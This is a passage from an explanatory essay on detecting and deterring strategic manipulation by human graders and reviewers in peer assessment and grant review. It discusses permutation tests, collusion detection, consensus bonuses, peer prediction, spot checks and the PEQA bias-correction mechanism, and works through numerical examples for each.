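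Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not control false alarms when reviewers are matched to proposals by expertise. The test could fail at ALMA, which since 2023 has adjusted rankings separately for each scientific category, so a galaxy proposal competes most directly with other galaxy proposals. A galaxy specialist who ranks galaxy proposals can therefore affect the standing of their own. If a reshuffle treats the specialist as the author of a comet proposal instead, their ranking hardly affects that proposal. Even if everyone is honest, the real total can then vary more than the reshuffled totals, and so fall in the lowest 5% too often. ALMA could reshuffle authors only within a category, but the guarantee against excess false alarms would hold only if it also assigned proposals at random within each category.

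An organiser who cannot use the alarm can still look at the effect size, which is the total divided by the number of authored works. An effect of −0.5 means that authors finish half a place higher on average with the rankings they submitted than with random ones. Under matched assignment, this might come from manipulation or from an innocent connection between people's work and their opinions. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that a large effect would be worrying either way, because it suggests that authors who review have an advantage over those who do not.

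### Lies that do not work

The test looks for rankings that improve the author's position, so it misses attempts that fail to do so. Stelmakh and colleagues confirmed in simulations that it cannot detect a class in which everyone reverses the true order, even with access to impartial rankings. If half a class reversed its rankings, as in the first round of the game, the best works would lose places and the worst would gain them, but the test would show nothing unusual.

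This blind spot has some merit, because reviewers can also reverse a ranking innocently. Donovan Meyer and colleagues mention that a few reviewers in ALMA's pilot were confused about whether 1 or 10 was the best rank. The observatory replaced its menus with a list that reviewers reorder by dragging. After the 2021 round, four applicants still suspected that a reviewer had ranked proposals the wrong way round. The observatory found that all four rankings were as submitted, which rules out a recording error. But each reviewer might have disagreed honestly, misunderstood the scale or tried to hurt a rival, and a penalty for reversed rankings would apply in all three cases.

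The test's low power without outside rankings is a more serious weakness, since most organisers have no such rankings. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over several runs of a course. If each run had the 16% detection rate that the test achieved in round three, and the totals were roughly normally distributed, the organiser would need to combine about 15 runs to detect manipulation 80% of the time. But if each run resembled round four, where the test raised an alarm only 1% of the time, the real total would tend to look better than an honest class's, and combining more runs would make detection even less likely.

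A test that finds no manipulation is therefore weak evidence of honesty. The cheating may have failed, the work may by chance have been assigned to graders in a way that hid it, or the cheats may have interfered with one another's efforts.

### An alarm that accuses nobody

An alarm means that at least one person's ranking probably depended on their own work, but the test deliberately does not identify the person. Stelmakh and colleagues write that it "does not allow for personal accusations" and so puts no extra pressure on individuals. The most negative contributions do not reliably identify cheats, because the cheat and the student with the mistaken proof both contributed −0.5, and an honest ranking can easily do the same by luck. An organiser who singled out graders this way would again be judging individuals on a handful of rankings, without the protection that the guarantee gives to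 the class.

Stelmakh and colleagues also warn against running the test on selected groups. An organiser who tests only the foreign students in a class, for instance, may make a discriminatory claim about them. Choosing groups after looking at the results would also invalidate the test's guarantee, since some group will usually look suspicious by chance. They advise fixing the procedure in advance.

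It is hard to base a penalty on this evidence. Fining a whole class of 20 because the test raised an alarm would punish honest members for others' cheating, much as price wars punish every firm in Green and Porter's cartel. It would also do little to deter anyone, because each cheat would keep the full benefit of a better position and know that one ranking barely changes the chance of an alarm.

The test is meant to help an organiser choose a system. Rules that stop graders from affecting their own results have drawbacks, including some loss of accuracy, so an organiser needs to know whether manipulation is bad enough to justify them. If the test gave clear evidence of manipulation and the effect was large, the organiser would have a reason to adopt such a rule without first finding anyone guilty.

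### Testing people who cooperate

Later work on detection also covers cheats who cooperate. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) distinguishes lone reviewers, who can mark down competitors without help, from rings whose members arrange to review each other's papers. It cites the 2021 test as an example of detecting lone cheats. The test can partly cover rings too, because the organiser decides which works count as a grader's own and could include those of suspected friends.

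Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, start from a suspected group instead. They delete all the group's reviews and measure how the results change in three ways, one of which concerns under-grading. For each paper that nobody in the group wrote, they subtract its average score with the group's reviews from its average without them, then add up the differences. A large total means that the group's reviews lowered the scores of other people's papers. They compare it with the totals for 200 randomly chosen groups of the same size, and flag the group if fewer than 1% of random groups would have a total as large.

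The test was tried on 2,594 submissions to the 2021 ICLR conference, with simulated cheats added. When about 20 colluding reviewers gave rivals 30% to 40% of the maximum score, the test almost always caught them. In a smaller set of telescope proposals, with 136 reviewers, around ten colluders were enough for the test to detect most strategies, but subtler ones, such as shifting each score by a tenth of the scale, needed larger groups. Much of the test's power comes from the group's size. At ICLR, 20 reviewers with three or four papers each produce 60 to 80 scores, far more than an organiser has for one person.

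False alarms stayed below 1%, but the simulations made honest groups easier to clear than they would be in practice. The conference does not reveal who wrote which review, so Rabinovitz and colleagues assigned the reviews to artificial reviewers at random. Each artificial reviewer's scores would therefore have come from several real people, and any consistent strictness would have disappeared. In a real conference, a group of strict but honest reviewers would also pull down other people's papers more than a random group does, and this measure would treat them the same as a ring.

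The problem is harder when the organiser has no suspects. For that case, Rabinovitz and colleagues sort reviewers into clusters by research interests and institution, then search each cluster for the people whose reviews had the most suspicious effect. They report that the procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm across all the groups it examines. But reviewers in some fields are honestly stricter than in others, and the clusters group people from the same field together. If organisers used scores for this test, they would need to compare a suspected group with others in its field, or collect rankings instead, which general strictness does not affect.

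## Rewarding agreement with other graders

The group test cannot identify which graders to reward or penalise. To decide that without knowing any true scores, an organiser can compare each grader with the others who judged the same work, treating agreement as a sign of honesty and disagreement as a sign of manipulation.

### Two neighbours and an audit

The reasoning works best when nobody makes mistakes. In *Targeting the Poor Using Community Information* (2002), the economist Ashok Rai analysed how an aid agency could use what neighbours know about each other. As Olckers and Walsh describe the model, two neighbours each report whether they are poor and whether the other is. Both know the truth, so if one claims to be poor and the other calls them rich, one is lying. The agency audits the pair and punishes the liar. If the threat keeps both honest, they never disagree and the agency never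 has to pay for an audit.

Two rich neighbours could still agree to call each other poor. Rai finds that the scheme resists such collusion if the agency gives each community a fixed sum, presumably because neighbours who lie together then gain no extra money. Rai also finds that the reports are useless if audits cannot verify them, so the agency can use disagreement only to decide which reports to check.

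If each neighbour knows their own circumstances but misjudges the other's one time in ten, an honest pair agrees only when both judgements are right, so 19% of honest pairs disagree. Among 100 pairs, ten of which include a rich person who claims to be poor, about 17 honest pairs and 9 dishonest ones will disagree, so about two thirds of the audits will go to honest pairs. An audit still exposes a false claim of poverty, but if it shows that somebody wrongly called a neighbour rich, the agency cannot tell whether that person lied or made a mistake.

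Real neighbours may well make such mistakes. In *How much do our neighbors really know?*, Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2026) had people in Central Java rank the welfare of others in their community. They found little evidence that the rankings reflected temporary changes in welfare better than the measures a central agency could use.

When graders give scores, the inference fails almost completely. Two honest graders with the 10 points of noise assumed earlier will differ by more than 5 points on 72% of papers. If one of them takes 5 points off every paper, the figure rises only to 74%.

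### A bonus for telescope applicants

An organiser can also reward agreement without accusing anybody. *Telescope Time Without Tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) proposes a way to do this when allocating telescope time. Each applicant ranks several competing proposals as they think the community would, ignoring their own preferences. The organiser combines the lists with a Borda count, then compares each applicant's list with the combined one. The applicant's own proposal moves up a few places if the two agree closely, and down if they agree badly.

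Merrifield and Saari wanted an incentive because Gibbard and Satterthwaite had proved that tactical voting can subvert any fair voting system with more than two possible outcomes. They tested the idea by simulating 100 applicants, of whom 85% ranked competently, 10% ranked at random, and 5% were "evil" and reversed the true order. The competent applicants could not distinguish proposals within ten places of each other. The agreement scores, which run from 0 for a reversed list to 1 for a perfect match, separated the three groups fairly well. Leaving out the worst scorers also improved the combined list.

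These simulated cheats were easy to find because they reversed their whole ranking. A cheat who marks down one rival and ranks the rest honestly would score much higher than they did. Merrifield and Saari suggested moving down anyone who scores below 0.3, but a random ranking of seven proposals scores only 0.33 on average, so the scheme would also penalise many referees who were merely incompetent.

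The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used the scheme in its 2013 trial, which covered proposals to its sensors programme. NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals* sets out the rules. Staff divided the proposals into groups of 25 to 40, and each applicant had 30 days to review and rank seven others from the same group. NSF disqualified the proposals of applicants who failed to do so. It awarded a bonus but never moved anyone down directly:

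bonus = 2a × (24 − Q) / 24.

Here *a* is the average gap between the scores of neighbouring proposals in the group's ranking, so a bonus of *a* is worth roughly one place. To find *Q*, NSF counts how many places apart each of the seven proposals is in the reviewer's and the group's rankings, and adds these up. The total is 0 for a perfect match and 24 for a reversed list. In NSF's example, the group ranks the proposals A to G and a reviewer ranks them D, A, E, G, F, B, C. This gives a *Q* of 18 and a bonus of half a place. The table shows the bonus for some other rankings.

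| Reviewer's ranking | Q | Bonus (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the group's | 0 | 2.0 |
| Two neighbouring proposals swapped | 2 | 1.8 |
| Best proposal moved to last, the rest in order | 12 | 1.0 |
| Random (average) | 16 | 0.7 |
| Reversed | 24 | 0 |

A cheat who moves the strongest rival from first to last loses enough bonus to drop one place. An honest reviewer who is no better than chance loses more, 1.3 places on average. The lie takes 6 points out of a possible 42 off the rival's total, which is about 3.6 places if the scores of 25 proposals are evenly spread from 0 to 1. The cheat therefore gains on the rival but drops about a place against everyone else, so the lie helps only if this rival is the one the cheat needs to beat.

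### What the bonus prevents and whom it hurts

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated NSF's design with 25 proposals and funding for the top 15%. Without a bonus, an applicant on the borderline could raise their chance of funding by as much as 30 percentage points by reversing their ranking of the other proposals. With the bonus, the same reversal lowered their chance by about 8 points. Naghizadeh and Liu conclude that the bonus is probably worth having, but they tested only this lie and acknowledge that others might lower competitors' standing and still earn some of the bonus.

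The bonus failed to deter people from cheating for a friend. In one simulation, an applicant with little chance of funding put an ally's proposal first and ranked the remaining six in reverse order. This lowered the applicant's own chance by about 0.3 percentage points and raised the ally's by nearly 30. The scheme can only take away the cheat's own bonus, which is worth very little to someone unlikely to win anyway.

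Honest reviewers lost out in several ways. Those who judged less accurately were less likely to be funded, however good their own proposals were. Accurate reviewers could also lose if an average proposal happened to land in several weak piles and came first in each. The proposal would then rank high in the group, and a reviewer who correctly placed it below better proposals would appear to be wrong. In the simulations, the bonus changed some reviewers' chances of funding by about 4 points even when everyone was honest and accurate, although NSF had expected everybody to move up equally if everybody reviewed well. Reviewers of controversial proposals also lost part of their bonus because they disagreed with each other.

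A reviewer who wants the bonus also has reason to hide an unusual opinion. Merrifield and Saari thought the greatest danger was that reviewers would stop supporting long shots, producing "conservative mediocrity". They suggested telling all applicants to favour exciting, speculative proposals, so that each would expect the others to do the same. The bonus would still reward reviewers for guessing what the others think.

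The evidence from the trial is thin. *A radical change in peer review*, a summary of a news report, says that the trial saved staff time and money and that the reviews seemed comparable in quality to the usual ones. The US National Institute of Food and Agriculture ran a similar trial in 2016. According to Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots*, its rankings did not differ significantly from those of standard review, although *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) notes that nobody had published the results. Similar rankings would suggest that sabotage did little damage, but they do not show that the bonus prevented it. Researchers who disliked NSF's scheme could also wait for the next deadline in February 2014, so the participants may have been unusually willing to cooperate.

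### When the consensus is wrong

CrowdGrader makes part of a student's grade depend on agreeing with other reviewers. Walsh's PeerRank rule, published in 2014, does the same but also gives more weight to marks from students who received good grades themselves. Because the weights and grades depend on each other, a computer repeats the calculation until the numbers settle, much as Google's PageRank did for web pages.

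In a simplified version with equal weights, suppose 90% of a student's grade is the average mark their work receives and 10% is 100 minus their average distance from the final marks. A cheat grades four papers, three of them accurately. The fourth is a rival's, which is worth 70, and the cheat gives it 50. The other three graders give it 70, so its average is 65. The cheat's mark is 15 points from that average, or 3.75 points when averaged over four papers, so the cheat loses about 0.4 points. The rival loses 4.5. The three honest graders also lose about 0.1 each, because the low mark moved the average away from theirs. With PeerRank's weights, the marks the rival gives would also count for less.

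Agreement is an even worse guide when most graders make the same mistake. Suppose four people grade a proof that looks worth about 80 but has a flaw that makes it worth 55. Only one grader, who is honest, notices the flaw. Another is a rival of the author. He thinks the work deserves 81 and wants to give it much less, but reports 75 to stay near the expected consensus. The organiser charges each grader 10 cents for every point between their mark and the average of the other three.

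| Grader | Believes | Reports | Average of the others | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, misses the flaw | 80 | 80 | 70.7 | $0.93 |
| Honest, misses the flaw | 82 | 82 | 70.0 | $1.20 |
| Honest, sees the flaw | 55 | 55 | 79.0 | $2.40 |
| Strategic | 81 | 75 | 72.3 | $0.27 |

The only accurate grader receives the largest penalty and the only dishonest one the smallest. Comparing each mark with the median of the others would not help the accurate grader, whose mark would then be 25 points from the median. If this grader had guessed what the others would report, the way to minimise the penalty would have been to give the proof 79 and not mention the flaw. Olckers and Walsh identify this as the main problem with rewarding consensus, since graders who expect a biased consensus have a reason to bias their own marks in the same way.

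The honest grader also pays the most if the other graders are all rivals of the author. If three of the four graders each mark a paper 10 points too low, the honest one is 10 points from the average of the others and pays $1.00, while each rival pays about $0.33.

Marking everything high also produces agreement. In the CrowdGrader class described earlier, most students ended up giving full marks to everything. The instructor announced a new procedure to penalise this, and the number of students doing it dropped sharply, but the procedure did not work and they soon went back to inflating marks. de Alfaro and colleagues had also built a version that asked for rankings, which prevents students from giving everybody the top mark. Students disliked it intensely, partly because they could not show whether two pieces of work were nearly equal or far apart.

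### Peer prediction step by step

Peer prediction tries to pay graders for honest reports when nobody can check the truth, using comparisons more sophisticated than whether two reports match. In a simple case, graders call each paper "good" or "weak", 70% of papers are good, and each grader's private impression is right 80% of the time. If an organiser paid each grader $1 whenever two graders matched, honest graders would earn $0.68 per paper on average. But if all the graders called every paper good without reading it, each would earn the full dollar.

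The organiser can fix this by also penalising agreement between reports that should have nothing to do with each other:

1. Pair two graders who have both marked the same paper, and pay each of them $1 if they agree about it.
2. Choose two further papers, one marked by each grader.
3. Charge each grader $1 if their reports on these two different papers match.

Honest graders call 62% of papers good, so their reports on different papers match by chance about 53% of the time. Their reports on the shared paper match 68% of the time, so they earn 68 − 53 = 15 cents on average. If they call every paper good, their reports always match on both the shared paper and the different ones, so they earn nothing.

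| What all graders do | Matching only | With the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | $0.68 | $0.15 |
| Call every paper good | $1.00 | $0 |
| Flip a coin | $0.50 | $0 |
| Call papers with many typos weak | $1.00 | $0.50 |

The last row assumes that half the papers have many typos and that every grader notices them. The graders then agree perfectly about each paper, and their reports vary enough to avoid much of the charge. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) describes this as a particular danger in peer assessment, where students could learn to grade superficial features instead of reading the work. The charge removes the reward for saying nothing, but graders can still do better by agreeing on something easy to see.

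The charge also helps graders who report uncommon faults. If 90% of papers are good, a grader who thinks a paper is weak expects another honest grader to agree only 38% of the time. If graders are paid only for matching, this grader does better by calling the paper good. With the charge, the grader earns about 12 cents on average for an honest "weak" and loses about 12 cents for a false "good", because matches on "good" happen so often by chance. This works only if other graders can see the fault too, so the grader who alone noticed the flaw in the proof would still lose.

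Another design, the peer truth serum, discourages uninformative agreement by paying more for matching on a rare report. In the example, a match on "good" would pay $1.61 and one on "weak" $2.63, the inverses of how often honest graders use each word. Honest graders would earn $1.32 on average, but if everyone said "good" they would earn $1.61, unless the organiser updated the frequencies to match the grades the class was reporting. De Alfaro and colleagues propose using the distribution of grades that the instructor expects, so that students do best when they all grade truthfully. They concede that this can be unfair to individuals, since an honest student's reward depends on whether the whole class is honest.

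Olckers and Walsh describe a further version, which Hussam and colleagues adapted for people judging each other. Graders give their own assessments and predict what the others will report, and they earn the highest reward by being honest on both if the others are honest. As with the other designs, this makes honesty an equilibrium but does not rule out all other equilibria. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which participants coordinated on uninformative reports.

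Classroom evidence is somewhat more encouraging. Students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, graded quizzes more accurately when an early form of the peer truth serum determined their extra credit than under simpler rewards. Burrell and Schoenebeck point out that the students may have worked harder rather than become more honest.

### The price of deterring a rival

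Even if everyone else is honest, the payments must be large enough to outweigh what a grader gains by marking down a rival. Suppose, in the example with 70% good papers, that a strategic grader calls a rival's good paper weak, and that each paper is used once in step 1 and once in step 3. The chance of a match falls from 74% to 26% in step 1 and from 62% to 38% in step 3. With the payment and the charge both set at $1, the grader loses 48 cents in payments and saves 24 cents in charges on average, so the lie costs 24 cents. If hurting the rival is worth $5 to the grader, the organiser has to raise both the payment and the charge to more than $20.

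At those stakes, an honest grader of ordinary accuracy loses more than $20 in about one round in six and gains more than that in about one in three. The payments are fair on average, but they are a poor measure of how well anyone graded a particular paper.

### Whether payments track accuracy

Burrell and Schoenebeck call this second property measurement integrity, meaning that graders' payments reflect the quality of their reports. They argue it matters especially for grades, because an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B.

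They simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Some students made more effort than others, and some were generous or strict, but all reported honestly. The researchers then checked whether the students with smaller errors received larger payments. Under the simplest rule, which penalises the squared distance from the average mark, payments after 15 assignments were almost perfectly correlated with accuracy. Most of the peer prediction mechanisms did worse than paying graders for matching, and their payments were a poor guide to how well students had graded.

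The researchers repeated the comparison with marks from four terms of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. The results were noisier, but the same five methods performed best, led by the two versions of the distance rule.

In a second set of simulations, some students manipulated their marks to improve their own payments. The distance rule did badly in these simulations. A student could climb the ranking of graders by hedging, reporting the midpoint between their honest mark and the class average. If the average is 7, a hedger gives 8 to work that deserves 9 and 5 to work that deserves 3. Like careless grading, hedging lowers the marks of the best work. Giving everything a 10 also earned high payments once most of the class was doing it.

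The methods that measured accuracy best were therefore among the easiest to exploit, and many that resisted manipulation measured accuracy poorly. The best compromise estimated each student's bias and reliability with a model from Piech and colleagues and used the estimates in a mechanism that penalises chance agreement. With one version, students gained essentially nothing from any of the strategies the researchers tried, and its payments still tracked accuracy better than those of most other mechanisms. It did fairly well even after a few assignments, when there was little information about each student.

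But none of the strategies in these simulations aimed to hurt a rival. The students cared only about their payments for grading, so a mechanism that scored well had removed their reasons to hedge or inflate. It might still fail against a grader willing to give up the payment to finish ahead of a competitor.

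## Checking graders against known scores and subtracting their bias

An organiser who knows the true scores of some papers can check graders against those scores instead of relying on graders to agree with one another. In a course with a marking guide, staff can grade a few papers themselves and compare the students' marks with their own. They can then reward or penalise the students according to the gap, or use the gap to correct the marks those students gave to other papers.

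### Regrading a sample of papers

In a plain spot check, staff regrade each paper with a fixed probability and reward its graders for agreeing with the staff grade. Graders of unchecked papers receive a fixed reward. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that if staff check often enough, careful and honest grading is a student's best choice whatever the other students do, because no student's reward depends on other students' marks. The staff's grades may contain random errors as long as they are right on average.

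The necessary share of checks is

cost of reading a paper / (a careful grader's expected reward from a check − a lazy grader's).

In the earlier example, 70% of papers are good, graders are right 80% of the time, and a grader earns $1 for a match minus a charge for matches on unrelated papers. If staff are as accurate as the students, a careful student earns 15 cents per check on average and a student who guesses earns nothing. If the effort of reading a paper is worth 3 cents, staff need to check 20% of papers for careful grading to cover that effort.

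Gao and colleagues prove that rewarding students for agreeing with each other on the unchecked papers does not reduce the number of checks needed under any of the peer prediction designs they examined. In the example, students could still agree to rate papers with many typos as weak, which earns each of them 50 cents per unchecked paper. Staff would have to check 76% of papers before honest grading paid better than that.

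*Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) describes software that runs spot checks in university courses. A teaching assistant regrades a paper using the students' marking guide, then rates each student's review out of 10. The software picks papers at random by default, but staff can also check a particular reviewer or a paper on which reviewers disagree. If a student appeals convincingly against a grade, staff regrade the paper and rate all its reviews. Appeals alone would discourage reviewers from giving low marks, because students don't appeal against high ones. Random checks can catch marks that are too high as well as those that are too low.

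The software can also mix in probe papers. It starts with 10 points for each review and subtracts the square of the error on every question, because someone who grades well may make small errors but not large ones. A student who is one point out on three questions scores 7, while a student who is three points out on one question scores 1. By default, students need 35 points over their five latest reviews before staff stop regrading everything they mark. Someone who deliberately took one point off each of three questions in all five reviews would score exactly 35, which is enough to end the regrading. Someone who graded three papers perfectly but misread one question by three points on each of the other two would score 32, and staff would keep regrading their work.

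The theory behind these checks concerns lazy students, who gain nothing from a classmate's low mark. Suppose instead that each point off a rival's paper is worth $1 to the grader. Staff check a share *p* of papers and charge λ dollars times the squared gap between the two marks. If the grader's noise is 10 points, the staff's scores are exact and the grader takes off *d* points, the expected payoff is

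d − pλ(d² + 100).

This is highest when the deduction *d* is 1/(2*pλ*), which is never zero. If staff check 20% of papers and *λ* is 0.5, the grader takes off 5 points, and an honest grader pays $10 per paper on average. Holding the deduction to 1 point would cost the honest grader $50 per paper. Checking more papers doesn't improve this trade-off, because the deduction and the honest grader's cost both depend only on *p* times *λ*.

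### Checking some marks more than others

Staff can save work by letting the chance of a check depend on the grade a student gives. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, work out the best way to do this when there are only two grades. In their model, a student grader earns a reward only if staff check the paper and agree with the grade the student gave.

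In one example, 80% of papers are good, students and staff are right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading a paper. A careful student agrees with the staff 82% of the time, and a lazy student who always says "good" agrees 74% of the time. The difference is so small that staff have to check half of all papers to make reading worthwhile. They can check fewer papers if they check "good" grades 10% of the time and "weak" grades 29% of the time. Always saying "good" then earns less, because it rarely leads to a check, and always saying "weak" earns no more, because it is usually wrong. With this approach, staff have to regrade only 18% of papers when each has three graders, and 23% when each has ten.

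Staff sometimes regrade a paper because one student called it weak, but do not use the result to reward the students who called it good. Rewarding them would give lazy students who always say "good" more chances to earn the reward, and staff would have to regrade more papers overall to keep careful reading worthwhile.

The saving makes it harder to deter rivals, whom the model leaves out. Suppose the effort of reading a paper is worth 3 cents, so the reward is 75 cents, and a student who has read a rival's good paper considers calling it weak.

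| Checking rule | "Good" checked | "Weak" checked | Papers regraded | Expected loss from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all grades | 50% | 50% | 50% | 28 cents |
| Depends on the grade | 10% | 29% | 18% | 4 cents |

Under the cheaper rule, an honest "good" rarely earns anything, so the student gives up little by lying. If the lie is worth $5 to the student, the reward has to be about $13 under the uniform rule and more than $90 under the cheaper one. An organiser who expects rivalry would need to recalculate the checking rates to include that motive.

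### Estimating bias from probe papers

Chakraborty and colleagues use known scores mainly to correct marks. Under their mechanism, called PEQA (Peer Evaluation with Quality Assurance), staff grade a small set of probe papers. Each student grades several papers, half of them probes, without knowing which are which. Staff then make two estimates for each student:

estimated bias = average of (reported score − true score) over the student's probes

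estimated reliability = (number of probes − 1) / (sum of squared differences between the student's errors and the estimated bias).

Probe papers receive the staff's score. For any other paper, staff subtract each grader's estimated bias from the reported score and take a weighted average:

assigned score = (√γ × μ + sum of √reliability × corrected report) / (√γ + sum of √reliability).

Here μ is the average true score, known from past exams, and γ is the inverse of the variance of true scores. The average has the same effect as an extra grader who gives every paper a score of μ.

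Suppose true scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, so √γ is 0.1. Two students grade a paper worth 85.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the two probes | −13 and −9 | +5 and −5 |
| Estimated bias | −11 | 0 |
| Estimated reliability | 1/8 | 1/50 |
| Weight (square root of reliability) | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Reported score | 73 | 88 |
| Corrected score | 84 | 88 |

The assigned score is 82.6. A simple average of the two reports would have been 80.5. If A had taken another 20 points off every paper, the estimated bias would have been −31 and the assigned score would still have been 82.6.

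If accuracy were the only concern, weighting graders by reliability would be better than weighting them by its square root. But Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, among weighted averages of this kind, only square-root weights give competitive students a reason to grade accurately however the organiser sets the marks for grading. In their simulations, these weights reduced accuracy only slightly.

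### Paying for accuracy

Students see their scores and can ask for a regrade, in which case staff assign the true score. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that students know what their work deserves and ask only if they received less. Each grader then earns

α × (accuracy with the grader's report − accuracy without it),

where accuracy is minus the squared difference between the assigned and true scores, and the organiser chooses α. In the example, the assigned score is 2.4 points too low, so its accuracy is −5.8. Without A's report, the score would have been 80.5 and the accuracy −19.9. If α is 0.1, A earns 1.4 marks. The same calculation gives B 1.1 marks.

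Chakraborty and colleagues prove two guarantees, assuming that a student's wellbeing rises with their own total score and falls with those of rivals:

- A grader's bias does not change the grader's expected wellbeing, whatever the other graders do. The bias is the same on the probes and on the other papers, so subtracting the estimate removes it.
- Greater reliability always increases the grader's expected wellbeing, provided that the weights the grader puts on other people's scores add up to no more than the weight on their own.

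Even a grader who wants rivals to do badly has reason to avoid random errors, partly because rivals can have low scores corrected by a regrade but keep high ones. Suppose a rival's paper is worth 75 and careless grading makes its score 10 points too high or too low with equal chance. The rival keeps an 85 but has a 65 corrected to 75, and so averages 80. If the errors were only 2 points, the rival would average 76.

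The proof needs the condition on weights because a grader's reports also affect the marks that fellow graders earn for accuracy. Someone who cared enough about keeping those marks down might grade badly on purpose. In a class of 100, a student who competes equally with everyone meets the condition if each classmate's score matters about a hundredth as much as their own. In a department of six, an employee who cares half as much about each colleague's score as about their own would break it. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the condition need only cover the people who grade the same paper. The guarantee about bias does not need the condition.

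In an extended version, grading accurately takes effort. Students then receive extra marks to make up for their rivals' scores, and the level of effort that is best for the class as a whole is an equilibrium. The extra marks leave the ranking of students unchanged, so they compensate students who care about the size of the gaps but not those who care only about their rank.

### Forgiving bias and penalising imprecision

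PEQA reverses the usual aim of punishing deliberate under-grading and forgiving error. Student A might be a harsh grader or might be trying to hurt rivals, but staff do not need to know which, because they add back the 11 points and impose no penalty either way. A even earns more marks than B, who was right on average but less consistent. An honest but inconsistent student can therefore earn less than a dishonest one who takes the same number of points off every paper.

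*Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, describes its mechanism in the abstract as penalising "deliberate under-performing" and explains in the introduction that graders are not punished for subjective biases. But the mechanism penalises imprecision, whether or not it is deliberate.

Subtracting a grader's bias has a large advantage over fines, which would also fall on honest but strict graders. It treats strict and strategic graders alike, and neither gains from giving low marks. No honest grader risks being accused of cheating, although imprecise ones lose marks for grading they may have done in good faith.

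### How much two probes reveal

Estimated biases are uncertain. If a grader's noise is 10 points, the average error on two probes has a standard error of 10/√2, or about 7 points. An honest, unbiased grader may therefore appear 7 points too harsh or too generous, and staff would then wrongly adjust all their other marks by that amount. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of one honest grader's corrected mark.

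| Probes per grader | Standard error of estimated bias | Typical error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 10.2 |

Without correction, the typical error is 10 points if graders have no bias, and 11.2 if their strictness varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. In the second case, correction makes marks less accurate with two probes and helps only with more than four.

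Correction is more useful when graders all err in the same direction. Suppose every grader takes 5 points off every paper. With two graders per paper, the typical error of a simple average is 8.7 points with or without correction. With four graders, correction reduces it from 7.1 points to 6.1.

An organiser could subtract only part of the estimated bias. With two probes and strictness that varies by 5 points, subtracting a third of it is most accurate and gives a typical error of 10.8 points. But a cheat who took 15 points off every paper would still lower each mark by 10. Subtracting the whole estimate would cancel deliberate bias, but it would make honest graders' marks noisier.

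Two probes give even less information about reliability, because the estimate depends only on the difference between the two errors. Errors of +3 and +4 make a grader look extremely reliable, and give them 20 times the weight that the same grader would get from errors of +10 and −10. About 8% of graders would get a weight at least ten times too large by luck. If the two errors are equal, the formula divides by zero, which would happen often on questions worth one or two marks, where many graders make no error.

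Such adjustments do not always help in real classes either. In *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*, Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015) collected marks from students and teaching assistants throughout a semester at the University of Hamburg. They tried a range of statistical and machine learning methods for combining the students' marks, and none was more accurate than the plain average. Correcting bias did help in Piech and colleagues' online course.

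### The classroom trial

Chakraborty and colleagues tested PEQA with students in an introductory computing course, who graded each other's answers to a weekly quiz in a supervised laboratory. One session of 27 students used the median rule, common in large online courses, under which a paper's score is the middle one of its graders' marks. Another session of 42 students used PEQA, with two probes among the five papers that each student graded. Students earned 650, 450, 250 or 50 rupees according to which quarter of the final ranking they finished in, so they could gain by marking others down. (The ethics committee did not allow the researchers to use course grades as the incentive.)

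Each session had three rounds, each covering a different part of the quiz. After each round, students saw how others had marked their work and how other graders had marked the papers they had graded. In each part, authors could ask for a regrade on some questions but not on others. In the table, positive numbers mean under-grading, whereas until now they have meant over-grading. The figures are percentages of the marks available.

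| Round | Median, regrade possible | Median, no regrade | PEQA, regrade possible | PEQA, no regrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 15.0 |

Chakraborty and colleagues expected more under-grading in the last round, because students would have nothing left to lose and might want to retaliate, but there had been little to retaliate against. The students in the PEQA session also had no reason to under-grade, since the instructions had told them that a constant bias would not change their classmates' expected scores. They may not have understood or believed this.

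The low marks could also have been honest errors. The third round was always the last part of the quiz, and both sessions graded the same questions. If the answers in that round were harder to judge, or if the marking guide seemed to call for strictness, both groups would have marked too low without trying to gain from it. Students also took off no more when the answer's author could not ask for a regrade, although a grader trying to gain would have taken off most then. But both questions in the round show the same shortfall, so one confusing question cannot explain it. A trial that varied the order of the questions could have distinguished between the explanations.

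PEQA's final scores in the third round were much closer to the instructor's. The published average gap between true and assigned scores is 14.8% under the median rule and −1.2% under PEQA, the negative sign meaning slightly generous scores. These figures appear to be hundredths of a point on a two-point question, not percentages of the marks. Under the median rule, 4 of the 27 papers received 1 point instead of 2, an average shortfall of 0.148 points, or 7.4% of the marks. Under PEQA, one of the 42 papers received half a point too much, an average of 0.012 points. The 2018 version of the table gives the same figures without percent signs.

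Chakraborty and colleagues report that the difference in the share of wrong scores, 4 in 27 against 1 in 42, is statistically significant (p = 0.03). Their test uses an approximation that suits larger numbers. Fisher's exact test, which avoids that approximation, gives p = 0.07. The trial is encouraging, but it recorded only five wrong scores.

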